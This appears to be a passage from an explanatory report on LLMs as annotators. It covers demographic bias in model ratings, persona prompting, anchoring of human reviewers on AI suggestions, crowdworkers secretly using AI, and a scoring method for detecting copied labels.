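| Four women | 50% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Model with no profile | 0% | 7% | 47% | 99% |
| Model told to answer as a woman | 84% | 97% | 99% | 100% |

Without a profile, the gaps between the model and the women are 0.50, 0.43, 0.28 and 0.24, which add up to 1.45. This total is the earth mover's distance, the amount of probability that would have to move to make the two rows match, multiplied by how many points it would move. The largest possible total is 4, so the similarity is

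1 − 1.45/4 = 0.64

When the model was told to answer as a woman, the similarity score barely changed, to 0.67, even though the model had gone from rating the comment too harshly to rating it too leniently.

Without profiles, all the base models and most of the instruction-tuned ones matched White annotators better than Black or Asian annotators. Among instruction-tuned models, similarity was on average 0.047 higher for White than for Black annotators, equivalent to moving about a fifth of the probability by one point on the scale. Averaged over the three tasks, every model also matched college-educated annotators best. Similarity was almost equal for men and women.

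Part of the racial gap may come from having fewer Black annotators for each text. Suppose a group is evenly split between ratings of 2 and 3, and a model predicts that split exactly. If only one member of the group rated the text, the model would score 0.875 instead of 1, because one person can't give both ratings. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with equal numbers of annotators. The order stayed the same for the instruction-tuned models and most base models, but the gaps shrank.

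### Telling a model whose views to give

A company might try to correct this default with sociodemographic prompting, which means telling the model to judge as a person from a particular group would, such as a Black woman or a 60-year-old man. In the same study, this made little difference to instruction-tuned models on average, but results improved for some groups and worsened for others. When the model had to rate offensiveness as a Black person would, the similarity of its ratings to those of Black annotators fell by 0.074. For Black women, it fell by 0.087.

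The profiles seem to have triggered stereotypes about who takes offence. The table converts the researchers' figures for instruction-tuned models to points on the five-point scale:

| Group | How far its offensiveness ratings differed from the average | How far its profile moved the models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.21 | +0.32 |
| White | −0.07 | −0.10 |
| Women | +0.01 | +0.16 |
| Men | +0.02 | −0.02 |

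The more a profile raised a model's ratings, the further those ratings moved from the group's. This suggests that many of the models had started too high, because if they had started at the average human rating, moving 0.32 points instead of 0.21 would still have brought them closer to the group's ratings.

The base models support the technique, since profiles improved ten of the 11 and results improved on average for every group. But some of this improvement came from correcting errors unrelated to the group. Models generally rated emails as less polite than people did, and most profiles raised the ratings. Only five of 11 profiles moved the models' ratings in the direction in which that group's ratings actually differed from other people's.

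Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, found stronger evidence that profiles can help. They tested five small open models on five tasks, using every possible combination of the annotators' recorded attributes as profiles. On toxicity, four of the five models agreed more closely with people when given a profile. One Mistral model's agreement rose from 0.276 to 0.323, where 1 is perfect, when the profile included the annotator's political affiliation and whether the annotator was LGBTQ. On a task about emotions, age alone raised the same model's accuracy by 12.9 percentage points, but every profile made two other models worse. On politeness, four of the five models did best with no profile.

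Longer profiles were usually no better. Agreement tended to peak with one to three attributes, and the full set of eight was never the best choice for toxicity. Some of this pattern may be luck, because Kamruzzaman and colleagues compared the best result for each number of attributes. Eight attributes can form 28 pairs but only one full set, so pairs had many more chances at a high score. It would be fairer to choose the best combination using one set of comments and score it on another.

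The result still differs from Zhang and Çöltekin's. Their trained model did well with long profiles, perhaps because it used them to recognize annotators. An LLM judge given only a profile in its prompt has no past labels to connect with that profile.

### People who check a model's suggestions

A company can also have a model suggest labels and pay people to correct them. Reviewers may anchor on the suggestion, or accept it to save effort. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied when this happens in *Bias in the Loop*, an experiment with 2,784 US crowdworkers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI", and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they controlled every error.

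The researchers randomly varied whether workers who rejected a figure had to enter the right one, whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, and whether the most accurate 10% of workers would get a £0.75 bonus. They scored everyone on the last seven tables, four of which had wrong suggestions.

Workers who had to enter the right figure accepted more wrong suggestions but rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. This difference disappeared after the researchers accounted for workers' characteristics. The bonus and the first three suggestions had no clear effect either.

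Workers' opinions of AI mattered more. About 1,200 workers had answered questions about AI a week earlier. Those with a favourable view accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate, even though this task had right answers and no obvious connection to politics or identity. A company could therefore get different labels from two groups of reviewers with the same demographics.

Detection depended most on the type of error. Workers caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the rules for counting emissions to spot. If five reviewers with these detection rates voted independently, the majority would catch 96% of the spelling errors and 18% of the rule errors. Human checking would remove most of the careless mistakes but leave most of the systematic ones, the kind a classifier can learn.

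Beck and colleagues' experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show whether the workers would have done better alone. Some would surely have misunderstood the rules anyway. The experiment does suggest that a company should test reviewers on difficult errors, because catching typing mistakes is weak evidence that they will notice other kinds of errors.

### Annotators who secretly use AI

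Sometimes a company pays for human judgment and gets a model's answers without knowing it. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 30–40% of crowdworkers used language models for a text summarization task, according to *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026). That estimate is three years old and covers a different task, so it is a poor guide to how many people use AI to choose labels today.

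Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI use. The true number of affected studies could be higher, since researchers can report only what they notice. The 44 mostly recognized AI use by writing style and unusually fast work, and only five had used detection software. Six had kept the suspect answers in their data without special treatment. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

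The problem also affects commercial chatbot training. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media report, describes how firms that do this work for OpenAI dismissed contractors for using AI. One contractor said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Mercor told 404 Media that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task. Neither the firms nor the contractors said how many people were involved.

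An internal document told reviewers of contractors' work not to use AI detectors, because they are unreliable, and to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". Reviewers look for repeated words, certain punctuation and very fast work. Such clues could count against honest people who write formal English, as the dispute over "delve" showed. They also help little when a contractor only clicks on the better of two replies.

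Copied labels can distort a result even if the annotator pool matches the population. Suppose half of the readers find the village comment toxic, but 30% of the annotators copy a model that labels it harmless. The share who flag it falls from 50% to 35%. Reweighting city and village annotators won't help if copying is equally common in both groups. Copied labels would also make the model look like a good replacement in the alternative annotator test, because some of the labels it is compared with would be its own.

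### Rewarding what the model doesn't supply

Zhang and colleagues proposed a way to find copied labels without knowing the right answers or analysing anyone's writing. The company first has a model label the items, then compares workers only on items to which the model gave the same label. Workers gain points when their answer matches another worker's answer to the same item, and lose points when it matches another worker's answer to a different item, so agreement that comes only from giving the same answer every time cancels out.

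In an invented example, the company's model labels 100 comments "not toxic", but 20 of them are sarcastic sneers. A careful worker flags those 20, and someone who copies the model flags none:

| Pair of workers | Agreement on the same comment | Agreement on different comments | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two careful workers | 100% | 68% | 0.32 |
| One careful worker, one who copies | 80% | 80% | 0 |
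| Two who copy | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Two careful workers score well because they share information that the model doesn't have. But the second row would look the same if the worker who flagged nothing had been an honest city annotator who missed the sarcasm. A lone village annotator among city annotators who missed it would score zero on these comments, as would someone who had copied every answer.

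The full mathematical guarantee requires the company's model to account for nearly everything that copied answers have in common with each other and with the truth. Zhang and colleagues tested this requirement with five models and found that it generally wasn't met. Even two sets of answers from the same model had something in common that a third set didn't explain.

A weaker condition did hold when the company used the same model as the cheaters. Labels from two people had more in common than labels from a person and the model, or two sets of labels from the model. This condition is enough to catch someone who copies answers or clicks at random, but not someone who forms an opinion and then blends it with the model's answer. A company also won't usually know which model its workers use.

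To test the new method in practice, the researchers replaced some workers in existing sets of labels with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, clicked at random or mostly gave the most common answer. They then measured how often each method scored a genuine worker higher than a cheater. On choices between chatbot replies, the new method did so 85% of the time, compared with 70% for the best alternative and 68% for the Dawid–Skene model. On labels for hateful, offensive and toxic comments, it beat the best alternative by only one or two percentage points. When none of the cheaters copied GPT-4, older methods often did better.

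Even at 85%, a genuine worker would score below a cheater in 15% of comparisons, so it would be unfair to refuse someone's pay on this score alone. The method will also become less useful as models get closer to human judgments. If careful workers and the model gave the same answer to every comment, every worker would score zero, and the company couldn't tell who had done the work.
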